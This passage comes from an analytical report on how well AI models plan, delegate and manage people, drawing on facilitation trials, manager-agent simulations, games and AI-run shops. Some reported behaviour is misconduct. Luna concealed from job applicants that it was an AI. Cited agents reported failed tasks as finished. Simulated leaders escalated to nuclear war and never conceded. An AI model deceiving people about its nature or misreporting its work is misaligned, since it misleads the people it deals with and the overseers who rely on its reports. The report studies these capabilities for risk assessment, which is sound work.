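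The table assumes that each human-led team has a different leader. Weidmann, Xu and Deming used every leader six times because they wanted to rate individuals, but here that would waste volunteers, since teams with the same leader share that leader's strengths and weaknesses. With a leader effect of 0.61, testers would need about 180 teams under 30 leaders to learn as much about human leaders in general as they would from 63 teams under 63 leaders. The model leads every team in its arm, so the result would apply only to that model with those instructions. Testers should therefore look for the best instructions beforehand, using separate teams.

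Measuring the volunteers' skills in advance saves some money. If those skills explain 30% of the variation in team scores, 275 teams per arm can give the same statistical power as 392 without those measurements.

### Why absence costs more

A trial with 63 teams per arm would probably detect an effect of 0.5. But if it found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.35 to 0.35, and if the true effect were 0.2, the trial would miss it about four times in five. A developer's report of "no significant effect" from such a trial would therefore be very weak evidence that there is no effect.

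No trial can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the developer has to choose the largest acceptable effect (the margin) and run enough teams to rule out anything bigger. If the model has no effect, 392 teams per arm give an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.2 or more. The same chance of ruling out 0.1 or more takes 1,570 teams per arm. Ruling out 0.2 also takes 1,570 per arm if the model helps a little, with a true effect of 0.1.

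The margin may need to be small because modest improvements can multiply. In the earlier five-task project, raising each task's chance of success from 50% to 55% would make the whole project about 60% more likely to succeed. It isn't obvious how to convert a museum website's score into a chance of success, so the developer would have to justify the margin separately.

### Two trials that come close

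No published study seems to have run the full reverse test. Experiments in which AI managers only rate or reward people leave out most of the work of organizing them. Two randomized trials come closer by having a model facilitate human groups as they solve hidden profile puzzles.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, compared GPT-4o directly with human facilitators. They assigned 281 groups of five to have no facilitator, a one-time reminder to share information, a human facilitator or GPT-4o as facilitator. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured Eldoron, but the facts given to each member favoured Myloria.

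GPT-4o was better than the human facilitators at getting people to share what they knew. Groups it facilitated mentioned about 2.5 more facts, out of 30, than groups with a human facilitator, and 2.9 more (0.61 standard deviations) than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of GPT-4o's groups, compared with 47% of the human-facilitated groups. GPT-4o named a particular member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

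But the groups didn't make better decisions. Only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 30% with a human facilitator and 31% with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Instead, they picked the city they had liked at the start.

With 70 groups in each of these arms, the trial is too small to show which kind of facilitator leads to better decisions. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from GPT-4o doing 22 percentage points worse than a person to doing 7 points better.

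A newer trial had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 facilitated two-thirds of the groups, either in the shared chat or through private messages to each member. It could summarize the discussion, prompt quiet members or argue against an early favourite, but it intervened only when it judged that this would help. It wasn't told which candidate was best.

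All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6% of those without it. The private and shared versions each had 26 correct groups out of 46. Part of the gain may come from greater agreement, since only unanimous groups could count as correct and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous.

The trials differ in too many other ways to credit the newer model. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed one, and had no instruction to challenge an early favourite. Its groups were also larger, and all their members initially leaned toward the same wrong answer, while Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that pointed to a different candidate. Still, the contrast suggests that testing one simple set-up isn't enough to conclude that a model can't help a group.

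Neither model could assign work or make the final decision, so neither was a leader in the sense of the original study. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators to compare them with, and those in the earlier trial were ordinary participants without special training.

### What an afternoon leaves out

In all of these experiments, people worked together for minutes and had little reason to want the team to fail. The leader of a months-long project also has to keep people interested after the first setback and replace those who leave. Some members may want the money more than the result, like the al-Qaeda member who kept the change from his travel allowance.

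These experiments routinely exclude groups that don't finish, which removes some of the evidence of a leader's contribution. Córdova and colleagues dropped 48 groups, mostly because someone failed to cast a final vote, and Alsobay and colleagues dropped 36 for similar reasons. That makes sense in a study of decisions, but holding a group together is part of organizing ability, so a reverse test should count a team that falls apart as a failure.

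Longer tests could include harmless versions of some of these problems. Experimenters could pay a volunteer a bonus for achieving a private goal that conflicts with the team's, or have an actor report unfinished work as done. They could simulate the need for secrecy by letting an observer read a random sample of messages and deducting points if the observer guesses the team's plan. None of this would reproduce the fear of arrest, which changes how much people will write down and whom they trust.

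Running hundreds of teams for three months would be extremely expensive. It might be more realistic to run many tests that last an afternoon and a few that last three months, and check whether the same leaders do well in both. The promotion data give some reason to expect this for people, but there is no equivalent evidence for models.

### What volunteers can agree to

This test has to use a harmless project, because running it on a harmful one would be unethical. A harmless project also requires no dangerous information and gives the model no obvious reason to refuse, so testers wouldn't have to remove its safeguards. But volunteers for a museum website may behave differently from people who have committed to a cause.

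Ethics boards approved both facilitation trials, and the participants consented. A test that gives a model real authority would need further protections, because even gentle facilitation can be unpleasant. One participant felt "a bit pressured" when GPT-4o singled them out. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based AI manager paid people 40% less than human managers did without a detectable drop in their motivation, so volunteers may not protest when a model treats them badly.

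The experimenters should therefore set the pay themselves, let volunteers leave without losing it, and keep the model inside the study's own chat, where a person can stop it. If they hide that the leader is a model, they should have a good reason and tell the volunteers afterward. Under these rules, the model can't offer a bonus or call someone who has stopped replying, so it may do worse than it would outside the experiment. Human leaders in the comparison teams should work under the same restrictions.

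## How well do models plan and delegate in simulations?

In simulations, the best models are good at choosing the next piece of work and fairly good at assigning tasks, but they seldom check on progress and often abandon their own plans. Almost all the followers and opponents in these tests are software, so the results apply only partly to groups of people.

### A manager agent and its task graph

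Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, describe a manager agent, an AI system that splits a goal into tasks, gives them to workers and follows their progress. The workers can be people or other AI agents. The manager has five functions:

- breaking a vague goal down into concrete tasks;
- assigning each task to a suitable worker;
- monitoring progress and clearing bottlenecks;
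- revising the plan when circumstances change;
- keeping the client informed.

These functions cover three of the four problems that Puranam and colleagues say any organization has to solve. They leave out reward, since none of them involves giving workers a reason to do the work.

The manager keeps its plan in a task graph, a diagram with a point for each task and an arrow wherever one task must wait for another. In one example, a client wants an updated quarterly report. The version adapted to that client fails a check, so the manager halts the work and must find another way to finish.

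The manager can take three kinds of action. It can gather information, for example by inspecting a task's output or reading the messages about it. It can change the graph by adding, removing or splitting tasks, or by making one task wait for another. It can also assign work to workers and send them messages.

Masters and colleagues model this as a "partially observable stochastic game". It is a game because the manager and the workers are separate players, each with their own preferences. It is stochastic because chance partly determines the results of their actions, such as how long a worker takes. It is partially observable because no player sees everything. The manager sees the task graph and the messages, but may not know what a finished document contains or whether the client cares most about speed, cost or quality. The client can also change priorities halfway through.

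A worker in this game can care more about its own tasks than about the whole project, so the game can represent groups like those Shapiro describes, whose members don't fully share their leaders' aims. But the published scores cover the finished work, compliance with the rules, the time taken and relations with the client. They don't measure how well a manager would handle such a worker.

### Why assigning everything at the start worked better

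Masters and colleagues built a simulator called MA-GYM and used it to test GPT-5 as the manager of AI agents and simulated people on 20 projects, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a university accreditation. GPT-5 managed each project in three ways, with five runs of each, and chance events could differ between runs.

The reasoning manager assessed the situation and chose a new action at every step. The second manager read the plan at the start, assigned every task to the most suitable worker, and then left the workers alone. The third had to take a randomly selected type of action. A language model graded each workflow's 10–25 expected deliverables, with more points for the important ones.

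| Manager | Goal completion (0 to 1) | Following the rules (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons at every step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigns every task at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Acts at random | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The reasoning manager's main problem was delay. In the simulator, a task starts only when it has a worker and everything it depends on is finished. About three-quarters of the reasoning manager's actions were assignments, so some tasks probably waited only because it had not yet assigned them. Tasks for the simulated people caused longer delays, because the tasks that depended on them had to wait. The average run lasted 46.9 simulated hours. Assigning everything at the start was much faster in 16 of the 20 workflows and saved almost 83 hours on the marketing campaign.

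GPT-5 may also have caused some of the waiting. It split tasks 217 times and added 234 dependencies, compared with 15 splits and 9 dependencies for the older GPT-4.1. Such detailed planning can prevent mistakes, but each new dependency can also make a task wait for another.

The reasoning manager was slower but broke fewer rules. Its advantage was larger in work with many documents and audits, such as contract negotiation. A group that one careless act could expose might be better off with the slower manager.

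The second manager still provided some leadership, because it decided who was best for each job. It didn't monitor the workers, but simulated workers don't lose interest when nobody checks on them. Among the human teams that Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues studied, monitoring and motivating mattered more than matching people to tasks. A manager that only assigned jobs at the start would probably do much worse with people than it did in MA-GYM.

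GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. It generally delivered more than GPT-4.1 but was hardly better at following rules or dealing with the client, which suggests that newer models may have improved unevenly too.

### Choosing experiments for someone else to run

More recent evidence covers one part of a manager's job, deciding what a skilled worker should do next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research, using eight problems in areas such as selecting training data for a language model.

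In most tests of this kind, a model both designs an experiment and writes the code for it, so a poor result may come from either the idea or the code. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by dividing the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes each experiment in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences between Researchers should come mainly from the experiments they asked for and the conclusions they drew.

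Another model checks each description before the Coder sees it, so the Researcher can't leave research decisions to the Coder. Dividing the work doesn't seem to handicap models, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it directed another copy of itself as when it did both jobs.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same arrangement, with at least two on each problem. They spent 4–16 hours reading about the subject beforehand and had no AI help designing experiments or interpreting results. The Coder wasn't told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

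The main score compares the computing time a Researcher needs to reach a certain result with the time the best expert needs. A model that takes 10 hours when the expert takes 20 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because scores varied greatly between problems and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

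The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled about every 15 months.

TasteVal is close to a reverse test with a single software follower. It is good evidence that a model can direct technical work at least as well as an expert. But Opus 5.5 is also excellent at programming and has expertise in the field. It could have written the code itself if the rules had allowed it, so its score doesn't show whether a model that is weak in a field could direct specialists in it.

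Models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway. A manager with these habits would sometimes reward people for lucky results and keep them working on a bad idea for too long.

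The problems also came with an exact score, which most organizers don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

The models also did not choose what to work on. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement, cites a METR assessment of AI agents inside four leading labs. METR found no evidence that any lab relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The operators of GTG-1002 likewise chose the targets themselves.

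### When a team of agents needs a leader

Someone also has to keep multiple workers from getting in each other's way. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured what teams lose when the workers have to do this themselves. They gave teams of one to five identical agents 20 small programming tasks. In some teams, the experimenters gave each agent fixed assignments. In the others, the agents chose their own tasks and messaged each other about them.

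Even a perfectly coordinated team of five won't work five times as fast if some tasks have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the work that can happen in parallel and n is the number of workers. With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times the speed of one agent if 90% of the work can happen in parallel, and about 1.2 times if only 20% can. A planner who finds a way to remove dependencies may therefore help more than one who recruits extra workers.

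| | Fixed assignments | Agents choose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work and started tasks before their prerequisites were done. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Larger teams sent even more messages.

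Fixed assignments also had drawbacks. When most of the tasks had to happen in order, the teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast. They also had to wait longer for slow members, since nobody else could take over the work. The extra wait was about a second for software agents, but a person who is ill or has lost interest can hold up a project for weeks.

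The experimenters assigned the tasks, so this study shows that clear roles help but not that a model can set them. MA-GYM provides some evidence that a model can, since GPT-5 made the assignments there. Together, the results suggest that allocating tasks sensibly once can help a lot even without later management, at least when the workers are reliable software.

Adding a leader to a discussion helped much less. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) turned three leadership styles from management research into rules for running a team of AI agents. A transactional leader checks each answer against a standard and either accepts it or asks for a revision. A transformational leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore. A situational leader opens up the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it once a majority forms.

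Kwak tested each leadership style with three models on four kinds of question, making 36 combinations, and compared the final answers with a vote on the agents' first answers. A leader improved accuracy in only two combinations. Both involved Llama 4 Scout answering questions about social norms, where the first vote was often wrong. Letting the agents talk without a leader also fixed many of those errors, and only the situational leader did better than leaderless discussion, by 8 percentage points.

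Kwak proposes that a leader helps when the team's first answer is often wrong and the team can find the right one, but unguided discussion doesn't get it there. The evidence that leaders help comes from a single combination, so Kwak calls this a hypothesis. But it resembles the earlier point that skilled people who would have succeeded anyway don't need the model. It also explains why leaders mattered much more in the hidden profile puzzles, where agents had to combine private clues that Kwak's agents didn't have.

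AI agents can be unreliable followers. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite research in which agents agreed with each other too readily and in which agents reported failed tasks as finished. An organizer of people has to watch for these problems too.

### Opponents in a nuclear crisis

Cooperative workers are a weak test of strategy, because a plan usually has to work against someone who wants it to fail. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves.

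On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

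Deadlines changed the results completely. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, no losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | no wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it escalated sharply. The records are short and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to that level. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

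The models often predicted each other well from past behaviour, but failed when that behaviour changed. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini once noted that an opponent might be using empty threats to hide a real strike, but still predicted only more threats, and lost.

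In an open-ended game, GPT-5.2 similarly wrote that its awareness of uncertainty hadn't improved its forecasts, then carried on as before. A model's ability to describe a weakness in its plan is therefore poor evidence that the model will fix the weakness.

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation.

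This test involves plenty of strategy but hardly any organizing of people. Apart from accidents, a leader's orders took effect immediately, with no generals to persuade and no ministers who might resign.

### Forgotten plans in Civilization VI

Long games test whether a model sticks to a strategy. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had models play Civilization VI, a computer game that can last 300 turns or more, in which each player builds a civilization. A player can win in several ways, including through science, religion or conquest. Early choices, such as where to found a city, limit a player's options much later.

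The models played the game using 76 software tools and saw only the game information they requested, whereas a person playing always sees the map and the scores. Every model also received a playbook that advised it to write down its plans in a diary and to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning.

Four models played 23 games between them and won three, all in the easiest scenario. Andrews and colleagues consider 23 games too few to rank the models, so they focused on how the models played.

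Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 checked their rivals' progress only every 30–75 turns. In all 20 defeats, the model could have seen that a rival was close to winning if it had checked at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, it didn't check at all during the last 20 turns. Checks of the wider strategic situation made up only about 1–2% of the models' actions and became no more frequent near the end of the game.

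The models also failed to carry out many of their own plans. Andrews and colleagues examined 142 commitments from the diaries, such as founding a second city. The models carried out 48–66% of them within ten turns, counting partly completed ones as half. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall figure only from 58% to 63%.

Some of those changes of plan may have been sensible, and the measure can't distinguish them from forgetting. Andrews and colleagues also don't claim that more checking would have won the games. They call the work a pilot and interpret the failures as departures from instructions, not as proof that the models lack the ability.

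Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a card game with 21 objectives, of which an expert player achieves 20. Here too, written advice helped only modestly. With a detailed strategy guide, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert, so providing a good strategy evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

Models may soon stop making these errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any model in the Civilization games, stayed focused throughout its long attacks on Zero Energy, though it had only one objective there and no rival to monitor.

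### Followers who forget, object and leave

A model's skill at dividing up work in simulations probably carries over fairly well to managing people, because many of the tasks and dependencies are the same whoever does the work. Assigning the work is harder with people, who exaggerate what they can do, have bad weeks and learn on the job, whereas MA-GYM's managers could read a description of each worker's skills. Masters and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes judging a new teammate's abilities and reliability from brief contact.

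The models' weak follow-up would do more harm if their workers were forgetful. TasteVal's Coder wrote a report after every experiment, and the Researcher could watch the results as they came in. People often forget to report, and a manager that checked on them as rarely as the models playing Civilization checked on their rivals would be slow to notice. But people also ask questions, volunteer bad news and remind the boss of promises. In Civilization, the models got no warning that a rival was about to win unless they asked, so their weakness may look worse in the game than it would in an office.

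People who object to a plan slow the project down, but they sometimes save it. Users' challenges exposed errors in Mythos 5.1's plans that a team of agreeable agents might have accepted. The models in Payne's games refused to concede anything, which would be a serious fault in a manager, who constantly has to compromise with staff. I doubt that this behavior would fully carry over to management, because the models were playing national leaders in a nuclear crisis and might be more flexible when a colleague asks for time off.

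Simulations are least informative about why people leave. In MA-GYM, workers can quit halfway through a project, but the experimenters decide when. This setup can test whether a manager replans well after losing someone, but not whether better treatment would have persuaded the person to stay, or whether someone who left angry would tell others about the project.

For these reasons, the results are more relevant to a model that advises a human leader than to one that leads alone. The leader can ask for a progress check every morning, listen to complaints and decide when to give way, while the model does the planning, which it does best. The errors in follow-up also only weakly support an inability argument, because a few lines of software could make a model check on its rivals every 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled checks and a lasting list of commitments but haven't tested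 them. A developer who relies on these weaknesses should first test the model with such aids.

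## What happens when a model manages real people?

In the best-documented cases, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, AI managers hired staff who could do the job and kept the businesses open. But they lost track of their own rules, rarely enforced them and needed people to correct their mistakes. Both businesses belong to Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies what goes wrong. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company judged its earlier agents good at small tasks but weak at long-term planning and general judgement. Eight months later, it put newer models in charge of employees.

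### A shop and a café

Andon Labs leased the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer. The company gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. SFist (2026) reports that Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

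The café opened in mid-April 2026, about two weeks after the shop, under an AI manager called Mona. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas make the coffee and get their instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

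Luna started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Press accounts disagree about which model it was using when it recommended its first dismissal in August. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the newer Claude Opus 4.8, so Andon Labs probably upgraded Luna before then. Andon Labs also switched Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Neither business has made a profit. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The café did worse, with 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) left in June, according to a wall screen seen by the reporter for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days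 in November brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

These losses are poor evidence of how well the models lead people. Andon Market sells an odd mix of paperbacks, board games and soap dispensers, and customers have to order by telephone from Luna even when a clerk is standing in front of them. Even an excellent team could lose money running a shop this way. The models' dealings with their staff are better evidence of how well they lead.

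### Hiring strangers

Recruiting people could be the hardest step for a misaligned model acting alone, but Luna and Mona both managed it within weeks. Mona advertised on LinkedIn and stated in the first line of the ad that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, including some with PhDs and some who worked in technology. Mona passed over those candidates and held a voice interview on Zoom with Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee.

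Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had no retail experience. Unlike Mona, Luna didn't mention in its ads that it was an AI, and it didn't always tell applicants unless they asked. Its reason was that disclosure "would confuse candidates" and put off good ones. Mona's ads still drew 30 applicants, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated, though some of them may have applied out of curiosity.

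Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so the applicants weren't really trusting a model. A model with no company behind it would have to convince strangers that it could and would pay them. The two businesses show that current models can write an ad, run an interview and choose someone suitable for an ordinary job, which is a smaller achievement than recruiting people without a company's backing.

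### Rotas, deliveries and days off

Luna's scheduling went wrong almost immediately. SFist says it failed to schedule any staff for the opening, while The Next Web says it lost the staff rota the day after and then emailed every employee asking for someone to come in.

Mona booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the staff. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody would be there and the driver had no key or door code. These are mostly failures to give people the information they need, one of the four problems every organization has to solve. The MA-GYM simulations couldn't have revealed them so clearly, because their simulated workers start as soon as their tasks are ready.

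The models approved all 26 requests for leave that Andon Labs counted across the two businesses, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized a report in The Decoder. Luna also approved shifts seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law. The state can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day of work, and Andon Labs would be liable as the legal employer.

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, stock and staff schedules, most of them without human input. When a tool breaks or a strategic question is unclear, Luna asks "the Board". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that the company would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical. It can do so only if someone notices the problem, and a seven-day rota doesn't look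 alarming to someone who doesn't know the rule.

### The first dismissal

Six days before hiring began, Luna wrote an employee handbook. It said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and that further lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only 6 of those 17 late arrivals. The employee also charged snacks to the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

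Luna did nothing decisive about this until staff at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the guidelines and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal only after a researcher pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

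People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna advised that a person should have the conversation.

Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act. The outcome depended heavily on people, who noticed the problem, raised the question of dismissal and supplied a fact that changed Luna's answer. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" also hints at what the questioner thinks. Luna itself assembled the evidence and reached a defensible conclusion. Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

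### Had Luna already warned the employee?

Accounts contradict each other on how Luna responded to lateness. The Next Web says Luna issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months. A blog post by Goryachev says it let every late arrival pass without a warning, and The Star says it routinely forgave the lateness until Andon Labs stepped in.

TechFeed's summary reports the researcher's statement that the employee had already received a written warning. But it also cites an earlier Andon Labs post, according to which Luna and Mona had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Both could be true if people at Andon Labs gave the written warning, or if the 27 cases came from a different period. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

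The diagnosis depends on whether Luna had already given a written warning. If it gave no warnings, it failed to enforce its policy. If it did give a written one, it must have lost track of both that warning and the handbook, because it later proposed a verbal warning. In that case, Luna was less lenient than most accounts suggest, but its memory was worse.

### The same decisions with other models

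Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it, and Andon Labs didn't explain why. The company also tested the much older GPT-4o after someone on the social network X predicted it wouldn't fire the employee, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

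With only three runs per model, a model that recommended dismissal exactly half the time would give the same answer in all three a quarter of the time. The difference between the strongest models and GPT-4o is probably real, but the order of the models in between could easily be due to chance. The replays compare only verdicts, so they don't show whether a stronger model would have noticed the lateness without a reminder.

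A more consistent verdict isn't necessarily better. Luna's alternative, a final warning and an improvement plan, was also reasonable, and some human managers would have preferred it. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. A tendency to fire people might come from that training as much as from better judgement.

Stronger models did no better at hiring the replacement. The leading applicant's record gave several reasons for concern, including frequent job changes, but every model recommended hiring the applicant, across all 21 replays. They treated the job changes as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them how the last employee had turned out, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

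That caution didn't last. Luna couldn't reach any of the references but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift, then again recommended hiring them. The models did the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then made one successful reference check a condition of employment, and the applicant didn't get the job.

So the models learned from the earlier mistake only to add a step to the procedure. They didn't seem to account for the step's purpose, since a reference that nobody can reach gives no reassurance. Mythos 5.1 was similarly overoptimistic in Anthropic's biological evaluations.

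### Which failures would last?

The mistakes at the two businesses fall into four groups, and some would be much easier to remove than others.

| Failure | Examples | What better software could do | What a stronger model might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Luna loses the handbook and the rota; Mona reorders supplies it already has | Keep rules, rotas and orders in files, and show them to the model when it needs them | Keep more in view and search its records unprompted |
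| Enforcement | Luna records 6 of 17 late arrivals; both managers approve all leave | Send an alert at the third late arrival | Act more consistently once it sees the record |
| Legal knowledge | Luna approves seven-day working | Block the rota or flag it for a person | Recognize the legal problem, if it thinks to check |
| Judgement | Luna recommends an applicant whose references it can't reach | Enforce a rule that people have already thought of | Perhaps little, since all seven models made the same choice at first |

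Memory looks like the most fixable problem. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, blamed Mona's repeated orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had access to it and ordered more. The café ended up with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An ordinary stock list would prevent most of these repeated orders.

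Mona made other purchases because it had a poor grasp of what the staff could do with the ingredients, a problem that a stock list wouldn't have fixed. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches.

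In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The shop lost money, and staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, the companies upgraded the model and added customer records, stock-keeping tools and payment links. Revenue improved and the loss-making weeks mostly disappeared, but the agent remained naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. Because the model and the tools changed together, we can't tell which helped more.

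The café's experience hints that newer models may also supervise people more closely. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona was flexible and undemanding when it ran on Gemini. After the change to GPT-5.5, it checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. That would be an improvement on the models that failed to check on their rivals in Civilization. But the café had no cinnamon buns on the day of the visit because Mona hadn't ordered any, and the comparison between models is one barista's impression.

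A human leader could make up for several of these weaknesses by asking a few good questions, as the staff at Andon Labs did with Luna. Poor judgement is harder to correct that way, because the leader has to recognize bad advice.

### Workers who filled the gaps

The employees did some of the managing. One clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, in an article that Slashdot quotes, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. The clerk sometimes ignores instructions from the AI, Luna, to check something in the back, because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asking for someone to remove it.

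Grzelczak persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance by pointing out that they went bad before anyone bought them. Mona usually gives way to the staff on small matters like this. The habit is useful because Mona can't see the food, and it is more encouraging than the stubbornness of the models in Payne's nuclear crisis games. But it works only if the staff know better and care enough to speak up.

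Employees can't fill every gap an AI manager leaves. In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division visited Andon Market and tried to buy something while Luna, the AI manager, was offline. The employee on duty had no authority to accept any form of payment. The doctors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, dealing with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs they had bought arrived broken. This was partly a failure to delegate, since a human manager who handled every sale personally would cause the same trouble whenever they were away.

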